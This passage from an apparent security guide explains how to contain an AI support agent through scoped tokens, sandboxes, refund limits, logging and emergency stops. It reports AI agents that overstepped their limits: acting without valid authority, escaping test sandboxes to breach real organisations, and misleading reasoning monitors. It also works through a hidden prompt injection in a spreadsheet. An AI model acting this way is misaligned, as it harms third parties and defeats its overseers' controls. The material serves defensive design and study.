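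A fixed policy can still be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and because it checks only tool calls, so it can't stop the agent from giving the user a misleading answer.

Progent assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Priya's requests usually are, so a system of this kind could work for the internal assistant. The support agent should keep using fixed rules because its requests come from strangers.

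### Check again when the call takes effect

An agent may act minutes or hours after someone approves its plan, and the facts can change in between. Suppose Priya approves a refund at 2:00, the customer's bank reverses the original payment at 2:01, and the agent requests the refund at 2:05. If the service relies on the 2:00 approval, the customer gets the money twice.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. In the other five, an approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. For example, one product ran an approved script after somebody rewrote it.

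He also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on tasks whose instructions allowed them to make an edit only while its approval and conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or a condition stopped holding without warning. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, though in many of these the agent had no way to find out. When the agents received a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but two smaller models still ignored or missed many notices.

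A tool for checking the current status helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol usually did, and its unauthorised completions fell to two, while Sonnet's fell only to 22. The service that makes the change should therefore check the status itself, regardless of what the agent has noticed.

Santos-Grueiro has the service check the exact action and make the change in a single step, so the authority cannot disappear in between. His checker added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

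The single step also matters when nobody withdraws anything. If the shop has refunded $970 today and two copies of the harness each request $30 at the same moment, both checks may read the total before either refund changes it. Both then pass, and the shop pays out $1,030. The refund service has to lock the total, check it and add the new refund before the next request can read the total.

The payment provider is a separate company, so the service can't include the payment in that step. It should record the refund first and then send it with a unique reference that the provider uses to recognise repeats. If the provider's reply gets lost, the amount should keep counting towards the daily total until the shop knows whether the refund went through.

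### Keep approvals outside the conversation

The conversation is an unreliable record of what a user has allowed, because harnesses summarise long conversations to save space and the summaries leave things out. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which the summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. A summary could omit an instruction such as "don't refund anything else on this order".

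Retries can cause the opposite problem, in which an old approval is used again. Suppose the refund policy lets Priya approve an exception to the one-refund rule, and she approves another $20 on the lamp. The harness crashes just after the payment and restarts from a saved conversation that includes her approval but not the payment, so the agent requests the $20 again. A single-use token doesn't prevent the duplicate payment if the harness can get a fresh token for the same approval.

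The refund service should therefore store each approval in a database that the agent can't edit, with the exact call, the approver, an expiry time and the number of uses left. The service reduces that number in the same step that records the refund, so after the crash it finds no uses left and rejects the call.

Standing permissions carry a similar risk. In AC4A, a permission lasts until somebody removes it, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later use the same permission to delete another on the same day. Sharma and Grossman suggest single-use permissions, though somebody would still have to decide when each one expires.

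### Approval fatigue and automatic review

Asking a person to approve every tool call works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier figures.

Anthropic tested whether people were still reading the prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't protecting their own projects, but that wouldn't easily explain the decline within a session.

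Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks calls before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first one blocked. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it directly.

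The reviewer's earlier score, 83% of overreaching actions caught, is based on only 52 real cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. When it missed an overreaching action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

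Auto mode struggles most when permission is ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The system failed to block 81% of the overreaching actions, partly because some kinds of action never go to the reviewer. It still failed to block 70% of those that should have gone to the reviewer. The test cases were much harder than everyday work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it is a better guide to what happens when instructions are vague.

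Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its recent models with the reviewer on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

An automatic reviewer is a good replacement for prompts that people approve without reading, but it shouldn't replace fixed rules, which can refuse a $500 refund every time. Anthropic partly accepts this, and its reviewer now has a category of actions it should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. Companies can add their own actions to this category.

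A person should still decide when an action is hard to undo, when it would give the agent more authority, when a mistake would be expensive, or when the shop's records can't settle the question. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. In the shop, the agent should send a person any refund over $50, any second refund on the same order, and any ticket where the customer's identity is unclear. A person should also approve every change to the refund policy. If that comes to five decisions a day, Priya has time to look into each one.

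People also seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of individual requests. For a long job, the internal assistant could show Priya its plan at the start, and the fixed rules would still apply to every call.

When a refund needs Priya's decision, the refund service should show her the customer, the order, the amount and any earlier refunds, all from the shop's own records. The agent's explanation can go underneath, labelled as the agent's. The service should carry out exactly the call it showed her, because some of the products in Santos-Grueiro's advisories displayed one command and ran another.

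## Combine the layers so that one failure is not enough

The support agent now has a flag, an identity, scoped tokens, network rules, a sandbox and a refund policy. An action should go ahead only if every layer that applies to it allows it, and a flag can only remove permission.

Written as sets, if *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the actions that each check on a route allows, the agent can use that route for

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

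Adding a check can only reduce what the agent can do, but adding a second route to the same resource can undo that reduction, because the agent can then do anything that either route allows. If the refund service applies five checks, but an old script on the harness's machine can call the payment provider directly, the five checks protect very little. The shop should therefore count the routes to its money first, and then the layers on each route.

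Different layers apply to different actions. A refund doesn't pass through the sandbox, and a script that adds up a column isn't checked against the refund policy. An action to which no layer applied would automatically satisfy the "every layer that applies" rule, so the shop should refuse any action for which it hasn't named at least one enforced check.

The rule also blocks some proper requests, because each layer will sometimes refuse one by mistake. If six layers apply and each wrongly refuses 1% of the time, about 5.9% of proper requests fail, or roughly one a day among the 20 tickets that get the refund tool. Fixed rules that compare an amount with a limit rarely make this mistake. Language models acting as reviewers make it more often, which is a reason to use few of them.

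### Two requests through the support agent

Suppose two tickets arrive on the same morning, and the flag makes the refund tool available for both. Ticket 4821 is about the broken lamp, and the agent proposes a $30 refund. Ticket 4852 comes from a customer who bought $480 of glassware in one order and attached a spreadsheet of the broken pieces. One cell, in white text on a white background, contains a note that the finance team has approved a full refund. The model accepts the note and proposes $480.

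| Layer | What it checks | Ticket 4821, $30 | Ticket 4852, $480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | What the script can open or contact | Not used | Allowed: the script opens one spreadsheet and prints its text, including the note |
| Feature flag | Whether this ticket gets the refund tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network rules | Whether the harness may connect to the refund service | Allowed | Allowed |
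| Agent identity | Whether the caller is the support agent's harness | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scoped credential | Whether the token covers this order and amount | Allowed: the token permits up to $50 on this order | **Refused**: $480 is over the token's limit |
| Refund policy | Whether the shop's records and limits permit the refund | Allowed | Not reached, but it would also refuse |

The first four layers work correctly on ticket 4852 and still let the request through, because the script is meant to report what the spreadsheet contains and the harness is calling a service it uses every day.

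The token's limit stops the $480 refund. A developer could easily forget to make the refund service enforce that limit, because the shop invented the claim and a standard library won't check it. The refund policy would then refuse the refund instead. If someone had mistyped the policy's limit as $500, the token's limit would still stop the refund, as long as the authorisation server didn't copy that limit from the same setting.

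If the note had asked for $50, every layer would have allowed it. The shop can't prevent every bad refund this way, but it can calculate how much they could cost in total.

### The most the agent could pay out

| Limits in force | Calculation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None: the agent can use a company-wide payments key | 40,000 orders × $60 | $2.4 million |
| $50 per ticket | 200 tickets × $50 | $10,000 a day |
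| $50 per ticket and $1,000 a day in total | The daily total | $1,000 a day |

The flag doesn't appear in the calculation. With a company-wide key, the shop stands to lose $2.4 million even if the flag is off.

A limit per ticket reduces the first day's loss by a factor of 240, and the daily total reduces it by another factor of ten. These figures are for one day, so the full loss also depends on how soon somebody notices the attack. An attack that runs from Friday evening to Monday morning spans four calendar days. It could cost $4,000 with the daily total, or $40,000 with only the limit per ticket.

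The shop should make the same calculation for the information each credential can expose. A credential that reads the whole order database exposes every customer's address at once, while one that opens only the order on the current ticket exposes at most 200 addresses a day.

These figures assume that the limits work. The shop should repeat the calculation with each part broken in turn to find out whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster.

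| What fails | Most money the shop could lose in a day |
|---|---|
| The flag is on for every ticket | $1,000 |
| The model obeys an attacker completely | $1,000 |
| A script escapes from the sandbox | None, though the attacker gets the spreadsheet on that machine |
| An attacker controls the harness | $1,000, and the attacker can also read the orders on open tickets |
| An attacker controls the refund service | $2.4 million |

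The last row shows where the shop still depends on a single component. The refund service holds the payment token and enforces both the token's limit and the refund policy, so a bad release or a break-in there could remove all the protection at once. Another check inside the same service wouldn't help much.

A daily cap at the payment provider would still limit losses if the shop's own controls failed, because a different company enforces it on different machines. The refund service also pays refunds for employees and the nightly returns job, so the cap has to leave room for them. If those refunds never exceed $4,000 a day, the shop could set the cap at $5,000, and the worst figure in the table would fall from $2.4 million to $5,000. If the provider doesn't offer a cap, the shop may be able to keep only enough money for a few days' refunds in the account that pays them. Whichever limit the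 shop uses, the refund service's credentials must not be able to change it.

### When layers fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, and each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

That is 0.0125%, or one attempt in 8,000. Now add a 1% chance of some shared cause that disables all three at once:

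0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

The chance of complete failure rises to about 1.012%, or one attempt in 99. Nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer that also fails 5% of the time, and is exposed to the same cause, lowers the total only to 1.001%. Halving the chance of the shared cause lowers the total to 0.51%. Once a team has a few reasonable layers, it will often gain more by separating those layers than by adding another.

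Nobody knows the real percentages for a particular company, and multiplying them understates the risk. A misconfigured firewall fails every time until someone fixes it, rather than one time in 20, so an attacker who finds the gap can keep using it. An attacker who gets past the first layer is also probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to get past the second. If the first layer fails 5% of the time, and the second and third each fail half the time once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 5% × 50% × 50%, or 1.25%, even without a single shared cause.

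Some shared causes turn up in almost any company.

| Shared cause | What could fail together in the shop | A way to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator account | The firewall, the agent's registration and the refund limits | A different administrator for payments |
| One proxy | The rules on outside connections, and the credentials that the proxy adds | A firewall that blocks every other way out, managed through a different account |
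| One configuration store | The flag, the token's limit and the refund policy | Flags in their own service, and limits in files that a second person must review |
| One reused credential | Access to orders, refunds and email | A separate credential for each service |

Language models can share weaknesses as well. If the shop asked a second copy of the same model to approve refunds and showed it the same spreadsheet, the note that misled the first copy might also mislead the second. Anthropic's automatic reviewer is less exposed to this because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls.

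The shop can look for shared causes of failure by checking each pair of layers for an account, machine, file or person that could turn off both. Six layers make only 15 pairs. A small company won't be able to separate everything, since the same engineer may run the firewall and the servers. It should at least ensure that the engineer's everyday account can't control the payment cap, because that separation protects the most money.

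### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

When OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working in separate containers, behind network rules that blocked direct connections. But the containers shared a package service, and many used the same credential to reach it.

OpenAI had already withdrawn the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after finding that agents had compromised the package service. This removed one shared cause of failure, but the service still connected environments that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI also detected the attack too late to prevent the damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and Hugging Face's public disclosure to 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next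 day.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private links that led outside. The tests also ran without some of OpenAI's usual product safeguards, because they were meant to measure how well the models could hack. This made security more dependent on containment.

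The main lesson OpenAI draws is that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, which should cover prevention, detection and mitigation. Two firewalls, for example, are both preventive controls. If an attacker gets past them, the company still needs a way to detect the intrusion and a way to limit the damage.

OpenAI also tells defenders to assume that a capable model may attack the controls themselves, and warns that a secure arrangement doesn't stay secure on its own. Gaps can come from a simple mistake or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. In the shop, one engineer might move the refund limits into the configuration store to make them easier to edit. A week later, another might let the flag service write to that store. Neither engineer meant to change who controls the refund limits, but anyone who can edit flags can now raise them.

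The redesign assumes that an attacker may already control a workload, a supporting service or a whole machine. Most parts of the redesign have a smaller equivalent in the shop.

| OpenAI's change | Failure it is meant to contain | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk model code must run in virtual machines | The code takes over its host | Scripts run in gVisor on a separate machine |
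| Two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster | Someone misconfigures or defeats one of them | The container has no network, and a cloud firewall also blocks the machine's outgoing connections |
| Workloads and services can't change their own network limits | An attacker opens a new way out | The scripts' machine and the proxy have no permission to edit the firewall |
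| Supporting services are isolated, restricted or replaced | A shared service provides a way around the barrier | Any package mirror is read-only and has no internet connection |
| High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access | The workload reaches the internet through something else | The shop removes every path it finds when it traces indirect routes |

The second row is the clearest example of independence. The sandbox and the wider cluster enforce separate restrictions, so a mistake in the sandbox's settings doesn't automatically lift the cluster's restrictions. The shop could lose this benefit if one script configured both its container and its cloud firewall, because a wrong value in that script would appear in both.

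OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to all cybersecurity workloads and to anything involving its Astra models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). High-risk workloads can use cached content at most, while other research workloads can fetch live web pages through a controlled service if OpenAI approves the case.

The August post also gives some idea of the work and delay involved. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it isn't using them. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many workloads had yet to meet the new requirements. A company that adds separation after an incident has to rebuild systems that people already depend on, so it's much easier to give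 two services different credentials at the start.

The new arrangement failed in part on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for about another two and a half hours. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient.

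So prevention failed, detection worked and mitigation failed. According to a statement in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's argument that the training was safe had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held, but detection doesn't limit the damage until something stops the model. OpenAI had named mitigation as a separate need after July, and the events of September showed why detection is not a substitute for it.

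OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published later that month, describes an offline environment and a large exercise in which the company's strongest models attacked the new boundaries. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These results make it hard to justify relying on any one of those barriers alone.

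By November, OpenAI had also set its frontier research models to stop producing output if the system that can halt them becomes unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). With this fail-safe default, an outage now interrupts research instead of leaving a model running when it can't be halted. The article, which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, notes that the company doesn't claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

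Nearly all the information about the redesign comes from OpenAI. Its admissions of failure are strong evidence that a shared service can undermine good isolation. There is much less evidence that the new layers will hold, since they have been in place for only a few months.

### What six cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns against relying on any single mechanism. The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued this guidance jointly with two American agencies and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The New Zealand centre dates it to 1 May 2026, two months before the July incident.

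The agencies recommend overlapping controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including users' input and tool calls. They also want companies to use separate agents for different functions, with strict limits on what passes between them.

One of their invented scenarios resembles the shop's situation. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company connects a third-party scheduling tool without reviewing its permissions and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the tool. The agent keeps relying on old permission decisions instead of checking each request, and poor separation lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

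That attack needs several weaknesses at once. If the scheduling tool had only a calendar credential, the attacker would gain little from compromising it. If the account system checked every request, the attacker couldn't reuse an old decision. If the refund service accepted only its own callers, the attacker couldn't reach the money through the ticket agent. Layers help because a company might easily miss one of these faults, and fixing any of the others would still reduce the damage.

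The agencies and OpenAI largely agree, but OpenAI puts more weight on independence. The agencies ask for independent monitoring systems, but for controls in general they ask only that the layers overlap. They also recommend a central policy service that decides on every request and suggest having agents check each other's work, and both of these could cause several layers to fail for the same reason.

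A central policy service is still a sensible choice for many companies. It applies the same rules everywhere, and an administrator can withdraw an agent's access in one place. But whoever controls it can grant anything that the other services don't check for themselves. The shop could use a central service for most decisions and keep the payment provider's cap outside its control. Agents that check each other give weaker protection if they run the same model and read the same text. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want a person's approval as well as agreement among agents. They also say that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

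Their strictest advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never grant it broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether another kind of automation could do the task with less risk, or whether the task needs doing at all.

Many companies have already gone further than the guidance advises. Anthropic gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and OpenAI can't measure a model's hacking skills by giving it only harmless work. The guidance is aimed largely at governments and critical infrastructure, where caution makes more sense than in a shop because a mistake can cut off a public service.

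The advice is still useful to the shop, which can use the worst-case figures to judge what counts as "low-risk". An agent that can use the company-wide payments key is high-risk, even if its job is only to refund broken lamps. With a working limit of $1,000 a day, the same job is low-risk for any shop that could absorb the loss. Customers' addresses are harder to classify. Even if they count as sensitive, it seems too strict to bar the agent from seeing orders and leave it answering general questions, because it can open only one order per ticket and reply only to the customer who placed it. That restriction is right for payroll or suppliers' bank details, where one wrong disclosure or change could do serious harm.

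### What to do first

A small shop can't build all of this before its agent answers a ticket. The agencies list some things that should be in place before any agent starts work, including least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends and a sandboxed environment. They don't say which to do first. The shop can decide by asking which step removes the most worst-case damage for the least work:

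1. **Remove tools and data that the agent doesn't need.** This costs almost nothing, and a tool that isn't there needs no further protection.
2. **Set a daily cap at the payment provider.** If the provider offers one, this may take only a few minutes, and it reduces the possible loss from $2.4 million to $5,000 even before the shop has written any code.
3. **Put the payment key behind the refund service.** The service enforces the limit on each refund and the $1,000 total. This takes more work, but the agent no longer needs a credential that could refund every order.
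4. **Run scripts with no network and no secrets.** Turning off the network is a single setting in the container command. Moving the scripts to a separate machine can follow.
5. **Give the agent its own account at each service.** An ordinary account with its own key is enough to begin with.
6. **Limit where the harness can connect.** A list of domain names will do at first, and an inspecting proxy can follow.
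7. **Separate the administrators.** Payments come first, for the reason given by the pairs of layers.

Workload identity, tokens bound to a key and stronger virtual machines can come later. They close real gaps, but in this shop a day spent on them protects less money than a day spent on the first few steps.

Until step 3 is finished, the agent can draft refunds and an employee can issue them. At 20 tickets a day and two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes, which is tolerable for a few weeks. It also follows the agencies' advice to introduce an agent in phases and gradually give it more access and independence. The shop should begin each phase only when the control that limits it is working, even if the trial is going well.

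Which control to add first depends on the agent. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may have no access to payments, but it can read files and run commands on the same machine as the developer's keys. Its owner should start with the sandbox, file restrictions and limits on outgoing connections. For an agent that researches suppliers on the open web, the first step is to keep private records away from it. In both cases, the owner can start by identifying where the agent could do the most damage today and placing a limit as close as possible to the resource at risk.

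## Test the controls, watch them, and stop the agent when they fail

The shop's worst-case figures assume that each limit is working. A limit can be missing for months before anyone notices, as Anthropic learned in July 2026 when it searched the records of its cybersecurity tests.

### The tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the 141,006-run review. In a typical test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments that were online even though Claude's prompt said they weren't. In six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into real organisations' systems. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

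Nobody noticed at the time. The earliest of these runs was in April, and Anthropic started looking on 23 July only because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything either.

Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Checking the paths takes the least work and is the most reliable of these measures. Someone who read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six runs. A script that tried to open a public website from inside an affected environment would have succeeded straight away, whatever the model was doing.

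In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live alert would have left plenty of time to intervene.

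Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the new explanation matters for monitoring. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it was misled by the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A rule that flags any outside connection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

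Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help because they also flag legitimate work, which in these tests consists of attacks. Irregular says it has fixed the problem, though CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that it gave few details. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the same flaw affected tests of OpenAI's and Meta's models, and that Irregular wouldn't say whether it had affected other clients.

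Most of this information comes from the companies involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate METR work, based only on that risk report.

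A connection test wouldn't have caught the problem described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. The missing control was a limit on what the model could do with that access.

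Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to write boundaries in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The shop should do the same, because an instruction still applies if the firewall fails.

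### A test plan for the support agent

Each layer needs to be tested with one request it must allow and one it must block. Every request to a crashed refund service fails, so the service would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests.

| Layer | Must pass | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | The harness offers the refund tool on a test ticket inside the 10% | The harness runs the refund tool on a test ticket outside the 10% |
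| Agent identity | The harness identifies itself to the refund service | An unregistered program on the same machine gets the support agent's identity |
| Scoped credential | A token for a test order refunds $1 on that order | The order database accepts the same token |
| Network rules | The harness reaches the model provider through the proxy | The harness connects directly to the payment provider |
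| Sandbox | A script totals a test spreadsheet | A script opens a public website or writes to the ticket's folder |
| Refund policy | The agent refunds $1 on the ticket's own order | The agent refunds $1 on another test customer's order |

The tester should confirm which layer refused each request. A $480 refund, for example, doesn't test the refund policy if the token's limit stops it first. To test the policy's $50 limit, the shop needs a test token that permits a $60 refund.

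These tests should run on the live system, because a copy may have different settings. The shop can create two test customers whose refunds go to its own card, so a failed control costs it a dollar. The shop will need a new test order each time, because the policy allows the agent only one refund per order.

Two further tests concern the flag, and they belong on a copy of the system connected to the payment provider's test mode:

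1. Force the flag on for every ticket, start the day's total at zero and request $50 refunds on 21 tickets. The first 20 should pass and bring the total to $1,000. The 21st must fail.
2. Block the harness's connection to the flag service. Try a refund while the harness still has cached rules, then restart it without them, which should make it fall back to "off" and stop offering the tool. Then send requests straight to the refund service. Its answers should be the same as before, and if any request now succeeds that used to fail, a flag is granting authority somewhere.

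The shop should run the live tests before the agent's first ticket, after every configuration change and every night. The nightly tests are meant to catch changes that nobody at the shop made, or that someone made by accident. Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website that Irregular hadn't found, and Irregular now recommends checking again before each run because new domains keep appearing. If the shop's $1,000 daily limit stopped working, the payment provider's cap would still limit losses to $5,000 a day. The shop could lose up to $35,000 before a weekly test found the fault, compared with about $5,000 with nightly tests.

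The plan only covers routes that somebody has thought of. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model look for others, first by studying the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. The model does this without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. People watch it closely, and it is instructed to stop and report if it gets out. The shop could run this test on a copy with no real data before launch, and again whenever it changes models.

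Anthropic also tells partners to check that each task can be solved, because agents often look for a workaround when a task can't be. One test ticket should therefore mention an order that doesn't exist. The agent should pass that ticket to Priya.

### What to log, and where

For ticket 4830, the refund service might write this record:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/support-agent",
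  "run": "90318",
  "user": "customer-20417",
  "ticket": "4830",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "76802", "amount_usd": 45 },
  "decision": "refused",
  "reason": "order belongs to another customer",
  "policy_version": "refunds-12",
  "previous_hash": "(hash of the record before this one)"
}
```

The policy version shows whether the rule behind a bad refund was wrong or the service failed to apply it. The time and any approval are just as important. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agents' logs through a monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor couldn't check any rule that depended on the order of events.

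The service should write the record itself, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The service should record the decision before it pays and the outcome afterwards. If it can't write to the log, it should refuse the refund, even though a logging fault will then stop refunds for everyone.

The log belongs in a separate account that the agent can't access and where the service can add records but can't change or delete them. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so editing an old record breaks the chain of hashes. Anyone who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes or delete records from the end, so the shop should send the latest hash each night to an account with a different administrator.

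Logs also collect private data, and they should not contain working tokens. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes and keeping any full text that investigators need in a store with tighter access.

A log that looks complete can still miss an action that took another route. Each night, the shop should compare the payment provider's list of refunds with its own log. A refund with no matching "allowed" record means that refunds can be made by another route or that the log is missing an entry.

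### Which events should alert someone

The shop has an easier job than Irregular because its agent does only a few things, so unusual events stand out.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A test request that must fail succeeds | Stop the agent automatically |
| The provider paid a refund that the log doesn't contain | Stop the agent automatically |
| The scripts' machine tries to open a connection | Stop the scripts and phone the engineer on call |
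| Someone changes the refund policy, the firewall or the agent's registration outside a planned update | Phone the engineer on call |
| Tickets are arriving but the log has been silent for 30 minutes | Pause refunds and phone the engineer on call |
| The day's refunds reach $800 | Message Priya |
| The refund service refuses five requests in an hour | Message Priya |
| The agent's bill for using the model doubles | Message Priya |

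An event in the third row warrants a phone call because the containers have no network. If the cloud firewall detects an attempt from that machine, something has probably got out of its container. The last row covers a theft like the one METR (2026) reported, in which attackers took a key for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit.

The thresholds are guesses, so the shop should adjust them after a few weeks. If Priya gets 20 messages a day, she will soon stop reading them. Each alert also needs a named person to respond and a deadline. OpenAI's staff saw an early warning before the Hugging Face attack and didn't act on it. At night the shop has to rely on automatic stops, like those in Anthropic's new classifier for its tests. When the classifier detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts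 a person.

### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained the agent also kept the EDR out. Anthropic explains that the whole virtual machine appeared to the EDR as a single opaque process.

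Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. An investigator can use the logs to find out which files the agent opened, but they may arrive too late for anyone to stop the agent. Anthropic advises anyone building a similar system to plan early for discussions about this limitation.

A company could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that takes over the machine might disable it. The company could instead monitor what enters and leaves the machine, such as network requests, shared files and tool calls. Monitoring from outside misses activity that stays inside the machine, but the agent can't switch it off.

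gVisor also hides some of the shop's activity, because the host's kernel receives the Sentry's system calls instead of the script's. But the shop loses less visibility than an office would, because each script has one spreadsheet, no network access and 60 seconds to run, and the runner can log the script, its output and how it ended. An agent that works all day in an employee's folders does far more that nobody can see, so live monitoring at the boundary is worthwhile there.

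### Stop the agent in an emergency

1. **Switch off the flag.** This is usually the fastest step, and it keeps the refund tool off new tickets. If the flag service doesn't respond, go straight to step 2.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** Block the agent's name at the refund service, stop the authorisation server from issuing it tokens, delete its SPIRE entry, and cancel its access to the email service and order database.
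3. **Cut the network.** Block the harness and the scripts' machine, and close connections that are already open, since many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. Leave the route to the log open.
4. **Halt the sandbox, then the harness.** Pause them and copy what investigators will need before deleting anything. The runner normally destroys each container when its script ends, so it needs an emergency setting that doesn't.
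5. **Check for unfinished or delegated work.** Look for refunds that the service has recorded but not yet sent, queued emails, scheduled retries, open approvals and running sub-agents.

Revoking credentials before halting the harness matters because many platforms automatically restart a program that stops. If the harness still had a valid registration, it would restart with a new identity and carry on. If data is already leaking, however, cutting the network should come first because it stops the leak immediately.

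The shop should put the first three steps in one script that Priya, her deputy and the engineer on call can each run without asking permission. If one of them stops the agent unnecessarily, customers wait a few hours for an answer.

### Why a cancelled token can keep working

Step 2 may not take effect at once. A service that checks tokens offline uses the authorisation server's public key to verify the signature, then reads the expiry time in the token. Cancelling a token changes neither, so the service accepts it until it expires.

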